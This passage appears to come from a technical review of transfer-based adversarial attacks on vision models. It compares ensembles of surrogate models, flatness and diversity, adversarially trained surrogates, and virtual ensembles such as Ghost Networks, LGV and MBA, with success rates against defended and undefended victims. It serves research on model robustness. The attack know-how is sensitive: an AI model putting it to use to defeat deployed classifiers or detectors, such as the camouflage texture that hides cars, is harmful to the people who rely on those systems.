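The factor $D$ is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues obtain it by equating the covariance of the surrogates' gradients with the curvature of the average loss. If every model in the population were identical, the excess loss with one surrogate would be zero, but the formula would still give $D/2$. Their more general theorem, which keeps the covariance and the curvature separate, correctly gives zero in this case.

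They acknowledge that public models do not meet the theorem's requirement of independent draws from one population. Their surrogates and victims are all public models trained on ImageNet, and the surrogates include eight RegNets and seven VGGs. They therefore treat the theory as a sign that attacks converge, but not as directly connected to their measurements.

### From one classifier to 64

Liu and colleagues collected 64 public classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers. They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and made targeted examples from 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255, half the usual size. The five target classes were cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The seven victim models included Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts, none of which were among the surrogates. The attack combined the Common Weakness Attack by Chen and colleagues with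 random changes to the image's frequencies, and ran for 40 steps.

They summarise the results with the formula

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the victim and the target class. Under this formula, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps no more than going from one to two, though it takes 32 additional models instead of one. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of more than 30% on ordinary classifiers. If they mean percentage points over the six doublings, each doubling added at least five. With small ensembles, success varied widely depending on which models they happened to draw.

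The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the number of surrogates. In a comparison on three victims and two target classes, adding the frequency changes to the attack raised success by 6 to 26 points, the same gain as doubling the number of surrogates one to five times at that rate.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%. If one surrogate gives a 30% success rate and each doubling adds ten percentage points, the formula predicts 90% for 64 surrogates and 110% for 256. Liu and colleagues accept that it fails as success approaches 100%, but growth may stop well before that. More surrogates only bring the attacker closer to the best image within the budget, and even that image may not fool every victim.

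Similar surrogates lower the ceiling further. If the quirks of any two surrogates have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $T$ of them removes only as much error as averaging

$$\frac{T}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, a figure chosen only for illustration, 64 surrogates are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than ten. This matters most when the victim does not share what the surrogates have in common, such as their training data.

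Liu and colleagues also state that the loss on the victim falls exponentially with the number of surrogates, but their plots suggest that it falls logarithmically. They plot both success and loss against the number of surrogates on a base-2 logarithmic axis, and fit the points with straight lines. A straight line on this axis means that the loss falls by a fixed amount each time the number of surrogates doubles. For example, if the loss were 8 with one surrogate and 2 with 64, it would be 5 with eight surrogates and 3 with 32. Exponential decline would give about 6.9 and 4.0. Logarithmic decline is much less favourable to the attacker, because the number of surrogates has to grow exponentially for the loss to fall steadily.

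### Victims with defences

The same examples also transferred better to six defended models as the ensemble grew, although all 64 surrogates were undefended. Four of the defences clean the image before classifying it. Success rose by more than 70% against one that removes perturbations with a trained denoising network, and by more than 30% against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. Success rose by more than 20% against two adversarially trained models.

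In an earlier version of the paper, by contrast, larger ensembles did not increase success on adversarially trained victims. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that scaling works only when surrogates and victims come from the same population, as their theorem assumes. The two adversarially trained models in the later version were trained on single-step adversarial examples, an early and relatively weak form of the defence, so the results may differ because the victims did. Either way, the later results do not show that a large ensemble of ordinary models can overcome adversarial training in general.

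### When averaging stalls

Liu and colleagues used the Common Weakness Attack because they found that plain averaging fails with many surrogates. They ran the ordinary momentum attack for ten steps with ensembles of one to 30 models and measured the averaged gradient. It shrank almost to nothing as they added models, and they report that the optimisation then stagnated. They suspect that the surrogates' gradients point in nearly random directions and cancel out. The Common Weakness Attack avoided the stagnation, and they also recommend SVRE.

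Averaging gradients that point in random directions would not cancel them completely. The average of $T$ perpendicular gradients of equal length is $1/\sqrt T$ times as long as each one, so with 30 models it should still have 18% of the original length. A sign-based attack takes full-sized steps however short the average gradient is, so it would stall only if the surrogates' gradients opposed one another or the signs of the average became too unreliable.

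A vanishing gradient is also ambiguous evidence, because the averaged gradient is also zero when the attack has reached the best point it can find on the surrogates. The finding is a good reason to doubt that equal weighting will keep improving as an ensemble grows, but it does not show that every large ensemble needs a special optimiser.

### Drawing a few surrogates at a time

An attacker can also use only a few surrogates at each step instead of averaging over the whole ensemble. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a large pool of CLIP encoders. It makes universal perturbations, each of which has to work on every image, within a budget of 12/255. The untargeted version lowers the cosine similarity between an encoder's embeddings of the clean and altered images.

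To choose encoders, X-Transfer gives each one the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is how often the attack has selected it, and $n$ is the total number of selections. A high $R_i$ means the perturbation is not yet fooling that encoder. The square root favours encoders the attack has rarely used. After 1,000 selections, for instance, it adds 0.37 for an encoder selected 100 times and 0.74 for one selected 25 times. The attack takes the encoders with the highest scores, averages their losses and updates the perturbation.

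The victims were nine encoders from outside the pool, tested on eight datasets. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. Huang and colleagues define untargeted success as the share of the original accuracy that the perturbation removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Targeted success is the share of images that the victim matches to the attacker's chosen text, so the two columns below are not comparable.

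| Encoders in the pool | Encoders used per step | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4 | not reported |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6 | 80.4 |

Untargeted success rose by an average of 5.2 points per doubling up to 16 encoders, and the next two doublings added 4.4 and 2.0 points. Targeted success gained 0.7 points from the last doubling. Growth had therefore fallen below a logarithmic rate while success was still well below 100%.

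The pools also differ in composition. The 32-encoder pool includes three pairs of checkpoints that appear to come from consecutive epochs of the same training run, so each pair is unlikely to count as two independent surrogates. The 64-encoder pool adds larger models, including a close relative of one victim. With other kinds of perturbation, success kept rising steeply up to 64 encoders, but in those experiments Huang and colleagues also penalised the perturbation's size less in the larger pools.

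The computation saved by running only part of the pool at each step is clearer than the benefit of making the pool very large. With the 16-encoder pool, using one encoder per step was about as successful as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

Selecting encoders by score contributed less than adding more of them. Choosing encoders at random gave 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the scoring rule, whereas moving from one encoder to 16 added 20.8 points. Huang and colleagues nevertheless credit the scores as the main reason for X-Transfer's success. Random draws of four classifiers from a pool of 20 also did well in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*.

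Using only some of the surrogates at each step suits universal perturbations particularly well, because the attacker optimises one perturbation over a whole dataset and so has plenty of steps in which to use every encoder. An attack that takes ten steps per image can't use 64 surrogates one at a time. Liu and colleagues' attack uses all 64 at each of its 40 steps, but that requires 2,560 surrogate updates per image, each averaged over several transformed copies.

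For most attackers, the first few additional surrogates are therefore the most worthwhile. Zou and colleagues found that success rose for every attack they compared when they went from four surrogates to six and then eight, although they also lengthened the attacks' inner loops. A better attack can help more than a larger ensemble. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), success fell as the researchers removed surrogates, but their attack with one surrogate still beat a rival attack that used three.

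A large pool also doesn't make up for surrogates of the wrong kind. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on two CLIP encoders that had been adversarially trained against perturbations of up to 2/255. Even with perturbations of up to 12/255, six times that limit, untargeted attacks succeeded only 13.4% of the time on one encoder and 6.6% on the other.

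## Whether diverse architectures or flat loss surfaces transfer best

Researchers disagree about what makes a good set of surrogates. Some want models that differ as much as possible, so that a perturbation cannot rely on the quirks of one design. Others want flat loss surfaces, so that a perturbation still works on a victim model whose loss surface differs slightly from the surrogates'. "Diversity" and "flatness" each have several meanings, and experiments often change more than one factor at a time.

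### What diversity and flatness mean

Surrogates may differ in architecture, in training data and method, or in the direction of their gradients. The usual measure of the last is the cosine similarity between two models' gradients on the same image:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\nabla_x J_A \cdot \nabla_x J_B}{\|\nabla_x J_A\|_2\,\|\nabla_x J_B\|_2}$$

A lower value means more diversity. Models can be diverse in one way but not in another. For example, the ResNets in the 2016 test had similar architectures, but their gradients were nearly at right angles to each other.

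A finished adversarial example is flat in the input if the loss stays nearly the same when the image is changed slightly further in any direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* distinguishes this from a second condition, that the gradient also stays small nearby. Its attack is designed to meet both conditions, and it beat other gradient-based attacks with all six pairs of surrogates tested.

Flatness in the weights is a property of a trained model. The training loss stays nearly the same when the weights move a little.

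Smoothness is also a property of the model, but it concerns the loss around clean images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure it by

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 J(x,y)\right)\right]$$

Here $\nabla_x^2 J$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother model. The gradient of a smooth surrogate changes slowly, so the direction computed at the original image remains a good approximation farther from that image.

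A set of surrogates can have flat loss surfaces without being diverse, and vice versa. Five adversarially trained ResNet-50s that differ only in their random initialization have flat loss surfaces but are not very diverse. A ResNet, a VGG and a transformer with ordinary training are diverse, but may all have sharply curved loss surfaces.

### The Common Weakness Attack

Chen and colleagues derived the Common Weakness Attack from an approximation of the loss on unseen models. Let $L_i$ be the attacker's loss on model $i$, which is low when the attack succeeds, and let $p_i$ be the image nearest to $x$ at which $L_i$ reaches a local minimum. The gradient at $p_i$ is zero, so the second-order expansion has no linear term, and the expected loss is roughly

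$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)\right]$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of $L_i$ at $p_i$. Chen and colleagues argue that the first term leaves little room for improvement, because local minima in neural networks tend to be about as low as the global one. To bound the second term, they assume that a model's curvature is uncorrelated with its distance from $x$:

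$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\|H_i\|_F\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - p_i\|_2^2\right]$$

The first factor is small when the loss is flat in the input. The second is small when the models' optima lie close to $x$, and therefore close to one another. Suppose an image has one pixel value, and two models' losses each have curvature 4, with optima at $-1$ and $+1$. At $x = 0$, the quadratic term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 1 = 2$ to each model's loss. Halving the curvature reduces this to 1, while halving the distance from $x$ to each optimum reduces it to 0.5.

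The expansion and the scaling-law derivation have the same weakness. Both omit the linear term, but the gradient need not be zero at the edge of the perturbation budget, so that term may matter more than the curvature.

To flatten the loss, the attack begins each step by moving the wrong way. It takes a small step that makes the image less adversarial, then computes its next gradients from there:

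$$x_t^0 = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)\right\}$$

Lowering the attack's loss at a nearby input where that loss is higher steers the attack towards regions where neighbouring inputs are also adversarial. The general technique, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), comes from model training, where it is used to find weights around which the loss is flat.

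To bring the optima closer, the attack then visits the surrogates one at a time. It takes a small step on each, with normalised gradients and momentum, and uses the total displacement to update the real image. The justification is a second bound:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x - p_i\|_2^2 \le -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_i \sum_{j<i} g_i^\top g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on surrogate $i$ and $M$ is the largest $\|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$. The left side cannot be negative, so the bound can hold only where the dot products add up to zero or less. This is the case at an optimum of the whole ensemble, where the gradients cancel. If the dot products there rise to zero, each gradient must be zero too, and the image is at an optimum of every surrogate. But $M$ is large when the loss is flat, so pursuing the first goal loosens the bound that justifies the second.

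Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 31 victims, of which 16 were ordinary classifiers, eight were adversarially trained and seven had other defences. The surrogates were four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained XCiT, a type of transformer. With perturbations limited to 16/255 and ten steps, the momentum version of the attack beat momentum with logit fusion by about 30 percentage points on the strongest defences. When combined with random changes to the image's frequencies, the attack had a success rate above 99% on most ordinary victims and 97.5% on DiffPure, the diffusion-based defence.

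Each step takes twice as much computation as a plain momentum step, but the attack still outperformed the competing attacks with only five steps. Plots of the loss around the final images also showed flatter regions and optima that were closer together.

The flatness step raised attack success on every kind of victim model, while the one-at-a-time step helped most when the victim resembled one of the surrogates. The one-at-a-time step beat plain momentum by nearly 30 points on the transformer ViT-B/16.

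Chen and colleagues' test on object detectors shows the same pattern. They optimised an adversarial patch on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 and measured the average precision of six other detectors, where lower is better for the attacker. On the four that were also YOLO models, mean precision was 38.8% with ordinary loss fusion and 8.6% with the Common Weakness Attack. On the two unrelated detectors, it was 34.7% and 20.0%. The improvement was therefore about twice as large on the YOLO models.

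There is still little theory on why flatness helps transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) both report that flat regions improve transfer, but neither explains why. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* gives an upper bound on the attack's expected failure on victims, made up of its failure on the surrogates, a penalty for sharpness, and a penalty for the difference between the surrogate and victim populations. Flatness reduces only the sharpness penalty, so even a perfectly flat example may fail on a victim unlike the surrogates.

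### Choosing surrogates whose gradients differ

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, designed a texture that hides a car from object detectors. They selected surrogates by measuring their gradients. The texture is visible camouflage rather than a small perturbation within a budget, but designing it also involved choosing which models to attack together.

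One selection method starts with the two detectors in a pool that have the lowest average gradient similarity. It then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any model already in the set is lowest. If one candidate has similarities of 0.05 and 0.30 to the current members, and another has 0.20 and 0.20, the rule picks the second. The method chose two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, Swin-T and ViTDet.

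In simulation, the texture pushed detection confidence below 50% in 82.1% of cases on unseen convolutional detectors and 80.0% on unseen transformers. When printed and fixed to a 1:18 scale model, it succeeded in 72.8% and 70.6% of cases, respectively.

Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which have similar designs, did far worse as a surrogate pair than pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Success rose as the set grew from two surrogates to four, but a fifth added very little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fifth model's gradients overlapping with those of the other four.

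There are two reasons for caution. First, the unseen detectors came from the same pool as the surrogates, so the selection rule could use the victims' gradients, which a real attacker would not have. Second, the rule always selects for less similarity, although Liu and colleagues warn that very different gradients conflict. An older ensemble attack transferred worse than a single-model attack when they gave it a more varied set of surrogates. Their own attack rescales conflicting gradients within small patches of the texture, so its results show that diversity helps when the optimiser can handle the conflict.

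### Diversity or a surrogate close to the victim

A varied set of surrogates may help because an example that fools very different models relies less on the quirks of any one. It may also help because one of the models is likely to resemble the victim. The second explanation fits the Common Weakness results on relatives of the surrogates. It also fits a comparison by Liu and colleagues that used one surrogate at a time, so diversity could not have helped. Against convolutional detectors, Swin-T, a transformer, worked better than the convolutional YOLOv3, and its gradients were more similar to the victims' gradients despite its different architecture.

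Using a surrogate with an architecture similar to the target's is not enough to make targeted attacks transfer. In the 2016 test, adversarial examples crafted on a single ResNet almost never made another ResNet predict the attacker's chosen label. Examples crafted on ensembles did make VGG-16 and GoogLeNet predict the chosen label, even though neither target had a closely related model among the surrogates used against it.

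Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training VGG-16 victims in several ways and attacking each with ResNet-18 surrogates, some trained normally and some trained like the victim. When the victim was trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, matching the training raised the average gradient similarity from 0.04 to 0.16 but lowered untargeted success from 69.3% to 54.4%. When the victim had strong adversarial training, matching raised success from 22.5% to 69.6%. These results make sense if a surrogate needs both smoothness and gradients similar to the victim's, because adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, while Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

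An attacker who knows nothing about the victim model cannot choose a close surrogate, so using a variety of surrogates is a reasonable hedge. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) similarly recommends that defenders test a model against at least one surrogate with similar internal representations and at least one with dissimilar ones.

### Adversarially trained surrogates

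Adversarial training changes a surrogate's smoothness and its gradient directions together, which makes its effects hard to predict. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and varied only its robustness, which they measured by the $L_2$ length of the perturbations used in training. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than 0.1 on the 0–255 scale.

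They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images for 300 steps, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures for convolutional victim models are means over eight models.

| Length used in training | Convolutional victims, logit attack | Convolutional victims, cross-entropy | ViT, logit attack | CLIP, logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43.2 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
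| 0.1 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 61.2 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Adversarial examples from a slightly robust surrogate transferred much better, even to transformers. With the logit attack, success against convolutional victims fell again at a length of 1, but with cross-entropy it kept rising. The best amount of robustness therefore depends on both the attack and the victim.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network still uses many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, whereas a very robust one does not. To test this, they altered images to match another image's internal representation in the surrogate, then measured how closely the representations matched in other networks. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity to the target's representation was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a surrogate trained on adversarial perturbations of length 0.1,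 and 0.33 again with one trained at length 5. Against adversarially trained victims, by contrast, attack success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues expected ensembles of slightly robust surrogates to transfer even better, but did not test any.

Zhang and colleagues describe the rise and fall as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training penalises the increase in loss under the worst perturbation $\delta$. Near a minimum of the loss, this increase is about

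$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\left(\nabla_x^2 J\right)\|\delta\|_2^2$$

so training against larger perturbations pushes the curvature down harder. In their measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off. Similarity to ordinary victims' gradients fell steadily as the budget grew. A small budget brings most of the smoothness at little cost in similarity, and beyond that point the cost keeps growing while the benefit does not. They suspect that similarity falls because training on adversarial images shifts the data away from what ordinary victims learned from.

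Across all their training methods, gradient similarity correlated with success more strongly than smoothness did in 22 of 24 combinations of victim and budget. The two exceptions were at 16/255, the largest budget. It makes sense that smoothness matters more there, since the surrogate's gradient has to stay useful over a greater distance.

They also compared ways to smooth a surrogate without adversarial images. One penalises the size of the logits' gradients with respect to the input, and another uses SAM to find weights around which the loss is flat. The table gives the mean untargeted success rate (%) over four victims. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

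| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial, small budget | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 74.2 | 69.8 |
| Flat weights (SAM) | 75.9 | 52.1 |
| Penalty and SAM together | 81.0 | 77.3 |

The input penalty gave smoother models than SAM on both datasets but transferred better only on ImageNette. SAM improved gradient similarity more consistently, which may explain why combining the two worked best. A single surrogate trained with both also beat an ensemble of variants fine-tuned from an ordinary model, by 64.5% to 53.4% in one targeted test. Those variants all came from one network, so the comparison did not test architectural diversity.

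A surrogate can have a smoother loss surface and still be similar to the victim. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that stopping the surrogate's training early both lowered its curvature and made its gradients more like the victims'. With an undertrained ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, a momentum attack reduced a GoogLeNet victim's accuracy to 5.6%, compared with 26.6% when the surrogate was fully trained. The gains were usually smaller on ImageNet, and they nearly disappeared with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate.

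In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained models of 36 architectures adversarially and took standard pretrained versions of the same architectures from a public collection. Their main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in both versions. They ran untargeted attacks at 16/255, using one surrogate at a time. The table shows the victims' mean accuracy (%), so lower figures mean better transfer.

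| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

Switching to a robust surrogate lowered accuracy by 35 points against adversarially trained victims, but by only six against ordinary ones. The pattern also held when the surrogate was convolutional and the victim a transformer, or the reverse. The 35-point drop suggests that when the victim is robust, using a surrogate with the same kind of training matters a great deal. The six-point drop is harder to explain this way, because ordinary surrogates were the closer match to ordinary victims, so the robust surrogates' smoother loss surfaces are the likelier cause.

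The two columns are less comparable with each other because accuracy also reflects images that a victim model misclassifies without any attack, and adversarial training usually makes these errors more common.

More robust surrogates do not always transfer better, even against defended victims. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted a strong white-box attack, then used models from each tenth of the ranking as surrogates to attack the others. Across nine attacks, a surrogate's robustness did not significantly affect transfer.

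The attack's settings also complicate these comparisons. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that randomly resizing the image at each step, a common way to improve transfer, helps with ordinary surrogates but can reduce transfer from robust ones. A test that uses the same settings for both may therefore favour one kind of surrogate.

### A comparison that would separate them

The case for smoothness is strongest for single surrogates, where researchers can change the training and keep the architecture fixed. For sets of surrogates, diversity has better support, since similar models add little to one another. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of ensembles made from one model largely to their lack of variety. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* comes closest to testing both together, with an attack that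 seeks flat regions over deliberately varied surrogates. Flatness and diversity each improved transfer. But a more varied set is also more likely to include a model close to the victim, so the result does not isolate the effect of diversity.

A cleaner test would compare four equally sized sets of surrogates: ordinary networks of one architecture, ordinary networks of several, slightly robust networks of one architecture, and slightly robust networks of several. Every set would use the same attack, perturbation budget and number of gradient computations. The victim models would come from families not included in any set, and the researchers would report how similar each victim's gradients were to those of its nearest surrogate.

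If ensembles of mixed architectures transferred better even to victims for which single-architecture ensembles had an equally similar surrogate, diversity itself would help. If that advantage disappeared, mixing would help by including a surrogate similar to the victim. If slightly robust networks of one architecture transferred as well as ordinary networks of several, an attacker could use models with smoother loss surfaces instead of varied architectures.

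## Building a virtual ensemble from one model

An attacker with only one trained network can create a virtual ensemble of surrogates to attack by varying that network instead of training several. The attacker can make random changes inside the network, save copies of its weights during extra training, or sample new weights from around the trained ones.

Many single-surrogate attacks vary the image rather than the model. At each step, they compute the gradient on a transformed copy of the image, $\nabla_x J(T(x), y; w)$, where $T$ is the transformation and $w$ the network's weights. An attack on a virtual ensemble uses the untransformed image and alters the weights or internal computations, $\nabla_x J(x, y; w')$. The distinction is not always clear. Gu and colleagues describe SIM, an attack that divides the image's pixel values by successive powers of two. Its inventors count the scaling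 step and the classifier together as a new model, so they see the scaled copies as an ensemble. The two approaches are also easy to combine. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) samples models and varies the input together.

### Ghost Networks

Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, made surrogates that need no training at all. Their method disturbs a network's internal values at random while the attack runs. For networks such as Inception v3, it uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. If $h_b$ is the input to block $b$ of the network and $f_b$ is what the block computes, the altered block gives

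$$h_{b+1} = f_b\left(\frac{r_b \odot h_b}{1 - \Lambda}\right)$$

Each element of $r_b$ is 0 with probability $\Lambda$ and 1 otherwise, and dividing by $1 - \Lambda$ keeps the average value unchanged. For Inception v3, $\Lambda$ is 0.006, so each block sets about six values in a thousand to zero, and the losses add up across blocks. In preliminary tests, enabling only a network's existing dropout layers did not improve transfer.

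ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Here the method multiplies the skipped input by a random number $\lambda_b$:

$$h_{b+1} = \lambda_b\, h_b + F_b(h_b)$$

An ordinary ResNet has $\lambda_b = 1$. For ResNet-50, the method draws each $\lambda_b$ between 0.78 and 1.22. Li and colleagues chose the ranges by increasing the disturbance until a network's accuracy fell by about 10%.

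The attack normally draws a new ghost at each step and computes one gradient on it, so ten steps use ten ghosts but take the same computation as attacking one model. The table shows success rates for untargeted momentum attacks crafted on ResNet-50 at 8/255, averaged over eight other models, three of them adversarially trained.

| Surrogates | Gradients per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 as trained | 1 | 29.4 |
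| One ghost for the whole attack | 1 | 17.4 |
| A new ghost at each step | 1 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghosts at each step | 10 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghosts at each step | 10 | 50.6 |

A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the network it came from, so the gain must come from using many. Using new ghosts at each step also helps, presumably because the attack can't overfit to a ghost it uses only once.

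Li and colleagues then compared ghosts with separately trained networks. Attacks using three ResNet-50s trained from different starting points had an average success rate of 46.8%. Attacks using thirty ghosts of one of those networks averaged 52.5%, while also computing three gradients per step. The paper's text reports this gap as 6.7 points, but the figures in its table differ by 5.7. Both averages appear to include the original ResNet-50, which the attacks fool almost every time, so the gap on unseen models is probably slightly larger.

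The three trained networks shared one architecture, so this is not a test against an ensemble of different architectures. When the researchers attacked five different networks and held out a sixth, adding ghosts of all five raised mean success from 73.1% to 82.2%, so ghosts can help even when the ensemble is already varied. They also help targeted attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) added ghosts to an attack crafted on ResNet-50 that already transformed the input, and success rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception v3.

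### LGV: collecting weights during extra training

*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) creates variations of a model by training it further, whereas ghost networks disturb the model without regard to what it has learned. LGV stands for "large geometric vicinity", the region of weights around a trained model. The attacker resumes training at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the original starting rate, which is high enough to keep the weights moving instead of settling. Saving the weights four times per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ten epochs gives 40 models. Each attack step uses the gradient of one of these models, taken in random order.

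Training the original ResNet-50 took 130 epochs, so LGV adds about 8% to the training compute. The attack takes no more compute than attacking one model.

Gubri and colleagues tested untargeted attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, using 50 steps without momentum. The figures below are means over eight victim models, four of which are ResNets or closely related architectures.

| Surrogates | Success (%) |
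|---|---|
| ResNet-50 as trained | 23.1 |
| The same, with random noise added to its weights | 31.4 |
| Ghost Networks | 33.6 |
| One model with the average of the 40 LGV weight sets | 50.3 |
| The same, with random noise added to its weights | 55.8 |
| The 40 LGV models | 70.9 |

In the same test, randomly resizing and padding the image reached 47.1% with the original ResNet-50, well above Ghost Networks, so varying a network's internals is not always better than varying the image.

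The noise results help explain why weights matter. Adding random noise directly to the image gradient did not improve transfer, whatever the noise's size. Noise in the weights also changes the gradient, but only in ways the network's structure allows. To first order, noise $e$ in the weights adds $M e$ to the image gradient, where the matrix $M$ describes how that gradient changes with each weight. The gradient therefore varies much more at some pixels than at others, and these variations are correlated across pixels. But weight noise improved transfer only within a narrow range of sizes.

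The LGV models were worse classifiers than the original, with a combined accuracy of 70.8% compared with 76.1%. Individually, they were also generally worse surrogates even though the loss around their weights was flatter, so flatness alone evidently does not make a model a better surrogate.

Averaging the 40 sets of weights into one model more than doubled the original's success rate, and attacking the 40 models themselves added another 21 points. This second gain is harder to explain. Write $\bar w$ for the average weights. To first order, each model's image gradient is

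$$\nabla_x J(x, y; w_k) \approx \nabla_x J(x, y; \bar w) + M\,(w_k - \bar w)$$

The deviations $w_k - \bar w$ add up to zero, so the average of the 40 gradients should approximately equal the gradient of the averaged model. If this approximation held and nothing else mattered, attacking the 40 models would be no better than attacking their average. However, the models may be too far apart for it to hold. Using a different model at each step may also help, because the variation then changes the attack's path instead of cancelling out.

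The directions of the deviations also matter. Gubri and colleagues took the deviations from one LGV run and added them to the average weights of another, which had started from an independently trained network. These deviations beat random noise by 8.6 points on average, but fell 7.5 points short of the second run's own deviations. Continued training therefore seems to find some directions that are useful for ResNet-50s in general and others that suit only one network.

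### Bayesian surrogates and MBA

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. The distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well. An attacker can draw any number of models from it. The LGV team had earlier used a method called cSGLD to collect a fixed set of such models during one training run. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Models Training* (2025) also uses checkpoints saved during one run as its surrogates.

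Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, drew new models during the attack. (They are a different group from the one behind Ghost Networks.) Their method has become known as MBA, for "more Bayesian attack". In its simplest form, it adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every trained weight $\hat w$ and raises the average loss over $M$ samples:

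$$\max_{x^{adv}} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} J(x^{adv}, y; w_i), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is loss fusion with equal weights, except that the surrogates can change at every step.

Random noise can land on weights that classify badly, so MBA first fine-tunes the network for ten epochs to make its neighbours work well too. Each update starts with the gradient $g$ of the training loss with respect to the weights. The method moves the weights a short distance along $g$, where the loss is higher, and measures the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients gives an estimate of the curvature, and the final update follows

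$$g + H\,\Delta w, \qquad \Delta w = \lambda\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $\lambda$ sets the distance. Each update takes two gradient computations instead of one, so ten epochs cost roughly as much as 20 ordinary ones.

The full version also uses a technique called SWAG to track how the weights vary during fine-tuning. SWAG centres the distribution on the average weights and adds more noise to the weights that moved more.

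Li and colleagues compared MBA, using only ResNet-50, with attacks crafted on an ensemble of four real architectures: ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, 50 steps and no momentum, MBA had an average success rate of 92.2% over seven victim models, compared with 46.6% for the real ensemble with equally weighted models and 57.5% for the same ensemble with SVRE.

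The table shows where the gain comes from, using the mean success rate from their results for three of those victims: VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121.

| Surrogates | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 as trained | 34.7 |
| Four architectures, equal weights | 56.1 |
| ResNet-50 with random noise, no fine-tuning | 61.9 |
| Four architectures, SVRE | 66.5 |
| LGV | 85.9 |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned, then random noise | 91.2 |
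| Full MBA | 97.6 |

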